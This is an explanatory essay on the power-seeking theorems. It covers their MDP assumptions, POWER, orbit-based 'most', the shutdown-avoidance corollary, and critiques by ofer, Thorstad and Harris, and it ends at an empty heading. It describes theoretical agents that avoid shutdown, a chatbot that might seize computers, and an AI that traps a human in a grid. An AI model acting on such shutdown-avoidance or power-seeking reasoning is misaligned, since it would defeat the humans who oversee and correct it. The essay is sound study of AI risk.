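# The environment assumptions behind power-seeking theorems, and attempts to relax them

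## The power-seeking theorems and the environments they assume

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, in certain environments, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep options open, and therefore to avoid events, such as a shutdown, that would close them. In 2008, before these theorems were proved, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, since resources and survival help with almost any goal. Later writers, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, took up this idea, now called instrumental convergence. In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate.

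The proofs in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) assume an agent that does whatever is best for its goal, with no built-in instincts. Its tendency to keep options open follows from the structure of its environment. The paper illustrates this with travel. Someone who has to reach a random point on Earth as fast as possible will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. If a long-range aircraft were parked on that person's lawn, the drive would waste time for nearly every destination. The traveller and the range of goals would be the same, but the change in environment would remove the tendency to start by driving to the airport.

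A power-seeking theorem is only as general as the class of environments its proof covers. Turner and colleagues revised their paper several times, and the results below come from the 2021 version, titled *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

### A graph with four states

The theorems assume that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends in that state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Turner and colleagues define the reward function separately from the MDP so that they can vary the goal while keeping the environment fixed.

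One small example illustrates all the definitions. An agent begins in a start state. It can go left into a dead end, which it can never leave, or right into a hall. It can stay in the hall indefinitely or move on to a garden, which it can never leave either. Turner and colleagues open their 2021 version with a larger graph of the same design, in which the right side contains a copy of the left side and more.

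The dead end and the garden are terminal states, which means no action leads out of them. Modellers often use a terminal state to represent shutdown. The hall is not terminal, because the agent can leave it, but the agent can also stay there for ever. A state where the agent can stay for ever is called a 1-cycle, so the hall and all terminal states are 1-cycles.

The discount rate, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. Reward one step ahead has weight γ, reward two steps ahead has weight γ², and so on. Apply the same weights to time rather than reward and the result is a visit distribution, a vector that records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. In symbols, for a policy π that begins in state s,

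$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[e_{s_t}],$$

where $e_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the state occupied at time t and 0 everywhere else. The example has three visit distributions from the start. At γ = 0.9 they are as follows.

| Route from the start | Start | Dead end | Hall | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then stay in the hall | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
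| Right, then on to the garden | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Each row sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. A policy's value is the sum of its row's entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. Suppose the rewards are 0 at the start, 0.6 at the dead end, 0.2 in the hall and 0.8 in the garden. Going left then has value 5.4, staying in the hall 1.8, and walking on to the garden 6.66, so the optimal policy goes right. With γ = 0.5 and the same rewards, going left has value 0.6 and going right at most 0.5, so the optimal policy goes left. The switch happens at γ = 2/3. Because the optimal policy can change while the environment and the goal stay the same, a claim about what is optimal for most goals has to come with a range of discount rates.

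At γ = 1 the sums in the visit distributions become infinite, so long-run averages replace them. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives a recurrent state distribution (RSD), the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state. States the agent only passes through get a share of zero. The example has three RSDs, which put all the agent's time in the dead end, the hall or the garden, respectively. If the graph let the agent alternate forever between two states, there would also be an RSD that gave each of them one half.

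### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve goals in general. They make this exact by averaging over goals. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s under the reward function R, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

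The subtraction removes the reward for the current state s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front cancels the growth of the sum as γ approaches 1, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the result does too.

The simplest reward distribution to work with is IID ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose each reward is uniform between 0 and 1. From the dead end the agent can only stay put, so the value after the subtraction is γ/(1 − γ) times the dead end's reward. The factor cancels, and POWER is the average of one uniform draw, 1/2. From the hall the agent can stay forever or leave for the garden, and it chooses whichever has the higher reward. POWER is then the average of the larger of two uniform draws, which is 2/3, because the largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1). Both values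 hold at every discount rate. From the start the agent can reach all three lasting options, so its POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4.

An action seeks POWER, relative to another action, if it leads on average to a state with more of it. Going right therefore seeks POWER compared with going left. An action that seeks POWER is not necessarily optimal for most goals, so the two properties need separate proofs. Turner and colleagues show this with a small graph in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, under uniform IID reward and γ = 1. The move toward less POWER is nonetheless optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Every lasting option it leaves open is also open after the other move, but by a longer route.

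### What "most reward functions" means

With IID reward, "most" can mean a probability above one half. In the four-state graph, going right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6 under uniform reward, which is close to 1/2 when γ is close to 0 and close to 2/3 when γ is close to 1. But nobody gives an AI system a goal by drawing a random reward for every state of the world. If the distribution over goals can be anything, it can favour any action. For example, if all the probability is on a reward function that gives reward only in the dead end, going left is certain to be optimal.

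The 2021 version deals with this by comparing each reward function with the others in its orbit, which is the set of reward functions made by permuting which states get which rewards. Take the reward function that assigns 1 to the dead end and 0 to every other state. Its orbit has four members, one for each state where the 1 can go. Right is optimal for two of them, where the 1 is in the hall or the garden. Left is optimal for one, where the 1 is in the dead end. The fourth, where the 1 is at the start, is a tie because nothing the agent does matters.

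The claim that $f_1 \ge f_2$ holds for most reward functions if every orbit contains at least as many members with $f_1 > f_2$ as with $f_1 < f_2$. The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions, where the orbit of a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distributions produced by permuting the states. The notation $f_1 \ge_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that the condition holds for the orbit of every $\mathcal{D}$.

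This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one in two ways. First, it allows ties. If the rewards 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 are assigned to the four states in all 24 possible ways, right is optimal for 16 assignments and left for 8 when γ is near 1. The split is 14 to 10 at γ = 0.5 and 12 to 12 near γ = 0, which the definition still counts as right being optimal for most assignments. Second, the definition ignores how likely each member of an orbit is. If an agent's designers are far more likely to write down one arrangement of rewards than its permutations, a majority within the orbit is poor evidence about the goal they will write down.

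If reward is IID across states, permuting the states leaves the reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The "most" inequality then becomes an ordinary inequality between two probabilities.

### Three results

The theorems also need the idea of one set of options containing a copy of another, which means that swapping some states in pairs turns the second set into a subset of the first. In the example, swapping the dead end with the hall turns the left-hand route (start, then dead end for ever) into the route that goes right and stays in the hall, which is one of the right-hand routes. So the right-hand visit distributions contain a copy of the left-hand one, with the route to the garden left over.

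Proposition 6.9 of the 2021 version concerns keeping options open. Suppose that the visit distributions available from s after action a contain a copy of those available after action a′. Then, for every γ from 0 to 1,

$$\text{POWER}(s_a,\gamma)\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \text{POWER}(s_{a'},\gamma)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}(s,a,\gamma)\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \mathbb{P}(s,a',\gamma).$$

Here $s_a$ is the state to which a leads (if the outcome is random, POWER is averaged over the possible next states), and $\mathbb{P}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that a is optimal in s. The inequalities mean that, for most reward functions, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ and is at least as likely to be optimal. The POWER inequality requires that the agent have no way back to s after taking a′. The optimality inequality requires that the only way from s to the states beyond a and a′ be to take one of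 those two actions, or an equivalent one, in s. The four-state graph meets both conditions, so the inequalities favor right over left at every discount rate.

To hold at every discount rate, the result requires the copy to match step by step. If a corridor is added on the right, where the agent spends one step before reaching the hall, the left-hand route no longer has an exact copy on the right, because every right-hand route passes through the corridor first. The conclusion can then fail. For example, if state rewards are IID with cumulative distribution x², which makes high rewards more common than low ones, going left is optimal with probability of about 0.51 at γ = 0.2. The right-hand routes spread their early weight over several states, which makes a very high total less likely, and at this discount rate the garden is too far away to make up for it.

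For agents that care only about the long run, Turner and colleagues prove a result that ignores the route. Theorem 6.13 takes two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from s, $D$ and $D'$. Suppose $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and suppose no state that appears in either set also appears in any other RSD that could be uniquely best for some reward function. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(D,\text{average})\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \mathbb{P}(D',\text{average}),$$

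where $\mathbb{P}(D,\text{average})$ is the probability that a policy with the highest long-run average reward ends up in a member of $D$. For most reward functions, in other words, such policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set of lasting options. In the graph with the corridor, $D'$ holds the dead end and $D$ holds the hall and the garden. The corridor has dropped out, because the agent spends no lasting share of its time there. Under any continuous IID reward the probability of ending up on the right is 2/3, with the corridor or without it.

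Corollary 6.14 is the special case that people usually have in mind when they talk about shutdown. If the agent can settle for ever in a state x and could also settle for ever in some other state y, then for most reward functions a policy with the highest average reward is at least as likely to end up somewhere other than x as in x:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{e_x\},\text{average})\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \mathbb{P}(\{e_x\},\text{average}).$$

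If x is the state that represents shutdown, the corollary covers shutdown. With IID reward, the margin can be calculated. In a grid world from Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, the agent can remain in any of 11 states, one of which is optimal to avoid under the textbook's goal. Each of the 11 is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policies for 10 out of 11 reward functions avoid that state when γ is close enough to 1. If the agent would end up there by default, then for the same 10 out of 11 it is optimal to prevent this, however long and complicated the prevention, because delay barely reduces the return when γ is near 1. The fraction depends on the modeller's decision to represent the bad outcome as one state among 11.

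### From the 2019 version to the 2021 version

The theorems were originally less general. The 2019 version assumed that every action had one certain result and that reward was IID, and its conclusions about where optimal policies go held only in the limit as γ approached 1. Its main theorem was that, in this limit, if one set of terminal states has more than K times as many members as another (with K at least 1), optimal policies are more than K times as likely to end up in the larger set. Turner and colleagues also proved that no action is favoured over any other at γ = 0. They could prove little about values of γ between 0 and 1, which they listed among the paper's shortcomings.

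By the time of his 2020 post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner had replaced the limit γ = 1 with a symmetry argument that works at intermediate discount rates, and had extended the results to stochastic environments. Three simplifications on his list remained: IID reward, an optimal agent, and a finite, fully observable environment. He had sketched proofs for non-IID reward but later took them down because the actual theorems looked different from what he had expected.

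In the next version of the paper, the theorems covered finite MDPs with stochastic transitions at every discount rate, but still assumed IID reward. Turner and colleagues wrote that they could prove little of interest without that assumption, since a sufficiently tailored distribution could favour any action. The 2021 theorems dropped it by using orbits. If a distribution is tailored to favour the dead end, its orbit contains a permuted version that favours the hall just as strongly, and the theorems compare how many distributions in the orbit favour each. The resulting claim is weaker than the one for IID reward, where Turner and colleagues could say "10 out of 11". For arbitrary distributions, the definition of "most" guarantees only that the claim holds, ties included, for at least half of each orbit.

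### What the theorems assume about the environment

After all these revisions, seven assumptions about the environment remain.

| Assumption | What it requires | A case outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | A finite number of states and actions | A robot arm with continuous position and speed |
| Fully observed | The agent sees the whole state | Poker, where the opponents' cards are hidden |
| Markov | The next state depends only on the present state and action | A machine that fails after heavy use, in a model that keeps no record of use |
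| Fixed dynamics | The transition probabilities never change | A market whose rules change halfway through |
| Known dynamics | The agent's policy is optimal for the true transition probabilities | A robot on its first day in a new building |
| Symmetry | One set of options contains a copy of another | Two branches with no matching routes or end points |
| One agent, outside the environment | No other decision-maker, and nothing in the environment alters the agent | Two firms in competition; a program that can edit its own code |

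Some of these assumptions are easier to relax than others. The Markov assumption is easy to relax when the next state depends on only the last n states. As Turner points out in the 2020 post, a modeller can treat each run of n states as one larger state and get an equivalent MDP to which the theorems apply. Full observation is harder to relax because a policy, as defined above, takes the present state as its input, so an agent that cannot see the state cannot follow one. Pac-Man fits the definition because everything that matters is on the screen.

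Turner and colleagues never list known dynamics as a condition, but the assumption is implicit in the word "optimal". $V^*_R$ is the highest value any policy could achieve given the true transition probabilities, whether or not the agent has any means of finding that policy. If the hall has a hidden door to ten more gardens, all ten count as options for the agent in the theorems.

The theorems also assume a single agent, which is easy to overlook. An MDP can represent other players only as part of the environment. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, the opponent's replies are a fixed rule built into the transition probabilities, so the model can't represent an opponent who adapts to the agent. In discussing their results, Turner and colleagues remark that optimal policies with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They present this as an extrapolation, and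 it has to be one, since the model contains no other agents.

Six of the assumptions fix the kind of model, and a modeller accepts or rejects them before reasoning about options. The remaining one, symmetry, holds in some finite MDPs and not others, so it has to be checked case by case. If every state leads to the same set of next states, for example, all states have equal POWER and no action keeps more options open than another, even though the other six assumptions hold.

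The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal, which trained systems rarely are, and that its goal is a reward function over states. Both assumptions have attracted plenty of criticism, but they can be varied without changing the environment and are separate from the questions in the table.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the gap between these assumptions and the real world. In an intermediate version they wrote that "most real-world tasks are partially observable" but still considered their results suggestive. In the 2021 version they wrote "many real-world tasks" instead, and warned that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also argue that it may not matter that nobody can write down an MDP of the real world, because ignorance of the model is no reason to think that it violates the theorems. Rather than defend one particular model, one can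 argue that no reasonable model of the task would lack the power-seeking tendency. For example, with IID reward and γ near 1, no reasonable model would have most goals favour shutdown.

This argument is a good reply to doubts about which finite MDP is the right one. It is weaker against the doubt that any finite, fully observed MDP is right, because it only covers models that already have the properties in the table. To extend the conclusion, someone has to prove a theorem for the wider class of environments or show that the wider class reduces to the old one, as n-step dependence does.

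## How often real environments have the required symmetry

How much the theorems explain depends on how many environments meet the symmetry condition. Turner and colleagues conclude that many real-world environments do, arguing from examples and common features rather than by counting or sampling environments. Nearly all of their case concerns a discount rate of γ = 1, where only lasting options matter. Their results for every discount rate require symmetries they call "hard-to-satisfy", because one set of options must contain a copy of another that matches it step by step.

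### The case that it is common

Shutdown is the easiest case. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so an agent whose best long-run option lies elsewhere must avoid shutdown entirely. The result for an ordinary 1-cycle is weaker. For most reward functions, a robot that could idle in the centre of a room will not settle there, but it may still cross the centre on its way somewhere else.

Irreversible choices often meet the condition too. Suppose action a leads to one set of RSDs and action a′ to another, the two sets share no states, and the first contains a copy of the second. Then, at γ = 1, a tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues consider such forks reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

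Options have the required copies when an environment's structure repeats. If a building has three similar rooms, the agent's position consists of a room number and a place in the room, and changing the room number maps the options in one room onto those in another. Suppose that one door locks the agent into a single room with 20 places to settle, while a second door gives it the other two rooms. Under IID reward with γ near 1, the second door is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because it leads to 40 of the 60 places.

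Turner and colleagues (2021) analyse a Pac-Man position in which going left runs the player into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of lasting options open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left when γ = 1. But in their model the game-over state shows the final board, so dying elsewhere leads to a different terminal state, which counts as another lasting option. The result is only about avoiding this immediate death, and does not establish how many goals favour staying alive indefinitely.

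In online discussions, Turner added the examples of tic-tac-toe, a gridworld with a vase, and SafeLife, a game-like environment for testing whether agents cause side effects, though he admitted that SafeLife fits only loosely. He also said that he can almost always apply the theorems to a new environment he imagines, apart from known gaps such as partial observability. This is decent evidence that the theorems are useful to him, but weak evidence about environments in general, because he thought of the examples himself and had built the theory to explain cases like these.

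### A one-way street

In the same discussions, the commenter ofer asked Turner for a reasonably simple description of the MDPs that the main claim covers, and for a reason to care about that class. By ofer's count, the paper has about 19 non-trivial definitions, and a reader has to work through them to find out whether the claim applies to a given environment.

In ofer's test case, a car drives down a one-way street with five states in a row. In each of the first four, the car can stay or drive on to the next. The fifth, which represents shutdown, is terminal. The numbers below are for uniform IID reward and γ near 1.

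| State | Lasting options still open | POWER | Share of reward functions that favour driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (the end) | 1 | 1/2 | none, since the car cannot move |

Staying in state 1 keeps every option open, and driving on permanently removes one. But driving on is optimal for four fifths of reward functions, because the best place to stop is usually further along. So in the first three states, most reward functions favour the action that leads to less POWER. Given this, ofer asked whether the environment violated some condition of the theorems, and if so, which one.

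Turner answered that the two sets of options overlap, because a car that stays in state 1 for now can still reach everything that a car in state 2 can reach. The fork condition above, which is Turner's test for when one action tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER, requires the two sets of lasting options to have no states in common. He agreed that the paper should have explained this. Shutdown automatically meets the no-overlap requirement, because an agent that has shut down can do nothing else.

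Turner also pointed out that the theorem does apply to the street as a whole. Four fifths of reward functions favour ending up in one of the first four states over ending up in the fifth. Yet at the start, four fifths of reward functions also favour an irreversible move toward the end of the street. This limits what "most goals avoid shutdown" implies about any single step.

### The vase

Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, since breaking it reduces the available options. However, ofer objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, there is another that favours a broken one, obtained by swapping the two conditions. Many other reward functions favour neither.

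A small model shows where each of them is right. A robot in a doorway can enter a room carefully or break a vase on the way in. It can break an intact vase later but can never repair a broken one. Swapping "intact" with "broken" turns the clumsy route into one of the careful ones, so the proposition that holds for every discount rate applies and favours careful entry. Under IID reward, however, the two ways of entering are equally likely to be optimal. The robot should go straight to whichever condition has the higher reward, and entering carefully only to break the vase afterwards is never the single best plan. This is consistent with the proposition, because its "most" allows ties.

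Suppose the room also has a second place further in, where the robot must stay once it arrives, and the robot can break an intact vase on the way there. It can then get reward from the intact vase at the first place and from the broken one at the second. With uniform IID reward and γ near 1, careful entry is optimal for 5/8 of reward functions, and only 3/8 favour breaking the vase at once. But for half of all reward functions the best final state has a broken vase, as ofer's swap implies. Turner drew the same distinction and said his claim covered only the immediate decision, though ofer doubted even that.

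### Counting the same environment in different ways

The answer for the vase changed when the model included a second place for the agent to stand. Based on this sensitivity, ofer objects more generally that a modeller could treat one state as a million states that merely look alike to us, and that those million states would outweigh everything else.

In the four-state graph from earlier, left leads to a dead end and right leads to a hall and then a garden. With uniform IID reward and γ near 1, right is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. If the dead end is replaced with three states among which the agent can move freely, the left side has three lasting options against two, and right is optimal for only 2/5. With a million states in place of the dead end, the fraction is about two in a million. In both modified graphs, the left side contains a copy of the right side, so the symmetry is reversed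 and the theorems correctly favour left. Modellers face the same choice of how many states to use whenever they divide a continuous space into cells.

Another construction of ofer's adds a log of the agent's past actions to the state and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. Suppose the agent presses a button twice, choosing L or R each time, and then stays where it is. The first press takes it left to a dead end or right to a hall. In the dead end, neither button moves it. In the hall, L keeps it there and R takes it to a garden. Adding the log increases the number of possible final states from three to four, because the dead end after L and L is now a different state from the dead end after L and R.

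| Model | Final options, left and right | POWER after left and after right | Share that favour right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dead end | 1 and 2 | 1/2 and 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Dead end split in three | 3 and 2 | 3/4 and 2/3 | 2/5 |
| One dead end, with an action log | 2 and 2 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

The log turns the graph into a regular tree, in which every state branches into the same number of new states and no two branches ever meet. Under IID reward, all the branches at any point then have the same POWER, and no action is optimal for more goals than another. A modeller can add a log to any environment, so ofer argued that the theorems would imply that adding one makes instrumental convergence disappear.

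A sales chatbot was ofer's example of an environment whose state is naturally a log. Turner agreed that POWER is constant if the state is the text of the conversation so far and that text keeps growing after the customer closes the browser window. Nothing that happens to the customer expands or restricts the chatbot's ability to produce more text, so the model contains nothing for it to protect. But ofer found this hard to accept if the state also records the rest of the world, because a chatbot after the customer's money might find a message that lets it seize control of computers. Turner replied that this describes one goal, and that a claim about instrumental convergence requires that most goals lead to the same actions.

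Turner's main defence was that a reward distribution that is IID over the original states is no longer IID when carried over to the model with the log, because every reward function in it ignores the log. Under that distribution, right is again optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. The tendency disappears only when goals can depend on the log, because a goal that can reward any sequence of button presses can make any behaviour optimal. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, had made the same point with the example of a robot that twitches constantly, which maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. Turner expected people to give AI systems more structured goals than that, and so expected convergence in practice.

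Under this defence, a majority within the orbit no longer reflects the goals Turner has in mind, because most of the orbit consists of goals he would call unstructured. If a goal ignores the log, the four final states have rewards of the form (x, x, y, z). There are 12 ways to arrange those values over the four states, and only two of these arrangements still ignore the log. Recovering the 2/3 requires an assumption about which differences between states a goal is likely to respond to, and the theorems do not supply one.

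Real environments may also contain something like the log. ofer pointed out that if an environment is deterministic and reversible in time, an observer could work out the full history of actions from the present state, except where two actions have the same effect. A security camera in the robot's room would provide much the same record. Turner replied that once an explosion has destroyed the robot, its choices no longer affect what the camera records, while the log goes on recording them. In reply, ofer imagined the robot locked in a small box, still choosing and still leaving traces inside it. That robot is dead for practical purposes, yet it has as many options as before.

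### Whether the agent's design settles the model

Turner concluded that he had been wrong to believe the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions. In a working system, a policy is a function from observations to actions. Once engineers have decided how to encode both, the real environment's response to each action determines the transition probabilities, so no modelling choice remains. Whether Pac-Man's game-over screen is one state or 5 googolplex states therefore depends on what the program feeds to the policy. Turner accepted that if there really were that many game-over states, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

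Another commenter replied that this moves the subjective decision into the choice of encoding. For example, Pac-Man could be encoded with three states (the start, the ghost and living happily ever after), and avoiding the ghost would then not count as seeking POWER. An agent using this encoding would play badly, so the commenter expected designers to reject it, and suggested that they balance simplicity against performance. Encodings near a good balance might be similar enough for their POWER-seeking tendencies to agree. After further discussion, the commenter accepted that, for a given encoding, the dynamics are a fact about the world.

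Turner never claimed that there is a single correct encoding. He would predict what future agents will do by combining the actual dynamics with beliefs about how people will build the agents and what goals agents of each design will have. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little practical difference to the prediction, but said he was not yet claiming this.

His reply works for systems that exist. For systems that nobody has built, the encoding is one more unknown, and the table above shows that even an ordinary choice, such as including the history in the input, can change the answer from 2/3 to 1/2. The reply also makes shutdown harder to analyse. Turner leaves hardware failures out of the Pac-Man model because they seem not worth modelling over the time it takes to train an agent, but an operator unplugging the computer is also outside the game. If the encoding has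 no state for that event, no theorem about the MDP can establish whether the agent would avoid it.

### Dreamland

This reply does not answer the philosopher David Thorstad's version of state splitting, because his version changes the environment itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. Every state in Dreamland leads to every other in one step, no path leads out, and each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. With 98 dream states in place of the dead end in the four-state graph, 98% of IID reward functions favour Dreamland when γ is near 1.

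Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case engineers could remove the danger by teaching agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value the dream states alike because it sees little difference between them. But then the number of states no longer predicts behaviour, and shutdown being only one state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

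Turner's remark about the googolplex game-over states commits him to the first answer for agents whose goals distinguish the dream states. That doesn't make the danger easy to remove, because nobody trains an agent on random rewards for dream states, and an agent whose goals concern the outside world would have no reason to enter, however large the network. But the same objection applies to the original argument for shutdown avoidance, which also assumes every state is equally likely to have the best reward, so the second answer is more damaging.

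The same paper gives the related example of an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else. Most rearrangements of those numbers would make the agent avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that we can learn little about real agents from this unless training could easily have produced the rearranged values, and the model does not represent training. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They do not prove this.

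Thorstad also questions whether an AI that keeps its options open would take resources from people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave the AI fewer agents to interact with. The theorems cannot settle this, because their environments contain only one agent.

### Calculating POWER without a symmetry

When no set of options contains a copy of another, the theorems do not apply, but POWER is still defined, and a computer can calculate it for a small environment. In a three-by-three grid where the agent can stay or move to an adjacent cell, for example, the centre looks like a better position than a corner, but the theorems cannot show this. They would need a swap of cells that turns the routes from the corner into routes from the centre. Such a swap would have to map the whole grid onto itself, and no symmetry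 of the grid moves a corner to the centre. At γ = 1 the theorems do apply, and every cell has POWER 9/10 under uniform IID reward because it can reach all nine cells. As γ approaches 0, only the next step counts, so POWER approaches 3/4 in the corner, which has three options, and 5/6 in the centre, which has five.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces MDPs with finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes. It proves that even in this framework, neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can be used to rank every pair of options an agent might face.

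In *Summary of the sequence*, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for larger grids with help from Simon Suo. They drew rewards for each cell independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, found the optimal policy for each draw with value iteration, and averaged the results. In a maze with γ = 0.01, junctions had the most POWER, corridors less and dead ends least, and a junction's position in the maze hardly mattered. With γ = 0.99, a handful of cells near the middle of the maze had the most POWER. The same shift appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

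Harris describes this as POWER concentrating in fewer and fewer states as agents become more far-sighted. The concentration is relative, because the colours in each map run from that map's lowest value to its highest. The absolute differences between neighbouring states must be small, since Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. So in an environment where the agent can undo every move, a very far-sighted agent loses almost nothing by taking one wrong step.

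Harris states that POWER always rises with γ. This is true in environments where the agent can stay put in every state, as it can on his grids, but not in all environments. The 2021 paper includes a state whose POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1. From that state, the agent can only move to a state it must leave on the next step.

A reader asked Harris whether babies would have more power than adults on this definition, since every decision in a finite life closes off others. He agreed, and proposed an experiment in which the agent moves to a "death" state after a fixed number of turns and can never leave. At γ = 1, the death state would be the only lasting option from everywhere, so all states would have equal POWER and every policy would be optimal. The results about lasting options are therefore uninformative about an agent that cannot avoid its end, and any power-seeking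 tendency would have to appear at lower discount rates.

Harris also used the grids to add a second agent, which the theorems leave out. He extended POWER to a pair of agents, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. When their goals were unrelated, they tended to compete over positions, so what was instrumentally good for one tended to be bad for the other. In a later part of the series, Harris barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which made the instrumental effects stronger. A far-sighted AI then valued being able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor by blocking the entrance. But blocking it would have removed many of the AI's own options, and in that calculation the AI preferred to keep them.

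Harris calls these results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in the settings he examined. They are calculations of what optimal agents would do under random rewards, so they rely on the assumption about goals that ofer and Thorstad dispute. Still, they suggest that POWER varies in an orderly way across grids that lack the exact copies the theorems require. How far this extends beyond grids is unknown.

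## Environments with chance in their transitions

The theorems have allowed chance in transitions since *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, but most discussion of them still uses deterministic examples. Turner and colleagues present a deterministic case study for clarity, and Thorstad restates the theorems in a simplified form where each action has one certain result, which he thinks makes no difference to his argument. Chance does make a large difference to the symmetry condition, because the copies the theorems need are much rarer in stochastic environments.

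Chance here means randomness in the world, such as a coin toss that has not happened yet, as opposed to an agent's ignorance of how its world works.

### Why the proofs allow chance

In a deterministic environment, an agent that settles in one state has an RSD with a 1 for that state and 0 everywhere else. When transitions involve chance, a policy might leave the agent in the hall with probability 1/2 and in the garden with probability 1/2. Its RSD then has two entries of 1/2, which makes the RSD a lottery over lasting states. The policy's long-run average reward is d · r, the sum of the RSD's entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state.

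The proof of Theorem 6.13 depends on the fact that if φ swaps some states in pairs, then (φd) · (φr) = d · r, because applying φ to both the RSD d and the reward function r only reorders the terms of the sum. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′ under φ, and that some reward function r makes the best option in D′ better than everything in D. Under φr, the best option in the copy has the value that the best option in D′ had under r, and no option in D′ has a higher value than D's best option had under r. So every reward function r that favours D′ has a partner φr that favours D.

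The entries of d can be any probabilities in this argument, so it works for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes.

### Lotteries have to match exactly

A swap changes which states the probabilities are assigned to, but not the probabilities themselves, so two lotteries match only if they have the same list of probabilities, in any order. Any two sure outcomes match, since each has a single entry of 1. A 50/50 lottery over two states matches any other 50/50 lottery, but not a 51/49 lottery. The same set of swaps must also work for every option in D′.

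The results still hold under some kinds of chance. If the door from the hall to the garden sticks and opens on 80% of attempts, an agent that keeps trying eventually gets through with probability 1. The RSDs are therefore unchanged, and going right is still optimal for 2/3 of IID reward functions when γ is near 1. Staying in the hall is still a step-by-step copy of staying in the dead end, so the result for every discount rate still applies. The results also hold when the chance has the same symmetry as the environment. For example, if three similar rooms have equally slippery floors, swapping the room numbers maps the slips in one room onto the slips in another.

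Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity in environmental dynamics" can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. A modeller should expect irregular probabilities when the numbers come from measurement. If trials give 0.50 for the left door and 0.51 for the right, the doors are no longer copies of each other in the model, even if the real doors are identical and the difference is sampling error.

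Two states of an MDP are equivalent, or bisimilar, if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns (2012) objects that an exact match is "not a robust concept", since the probabilities in a model are usually estimates. Ferns replaces this yes-or-no test, which the power-seeking theorems still use, with a distance between states that stays small when the probabilities change slightly.

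Corollary 6.14, the shutdown result, doesn't need a larger matching structure, but only because it assumes that the agent can settle with certainty in either of two states. If every plan carries some risk of ending up elsewhere, there may be no such states. In Pac-Man, when the ghosts follow fixed rules, each plan leads to one final board, and any final board can be swapped with any other. If the ghosts moved at random, each plan would produce its own probability distribution over thousands of boards, and a swap would have to match all of those probabilities.

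### A sure outcome against two gambles

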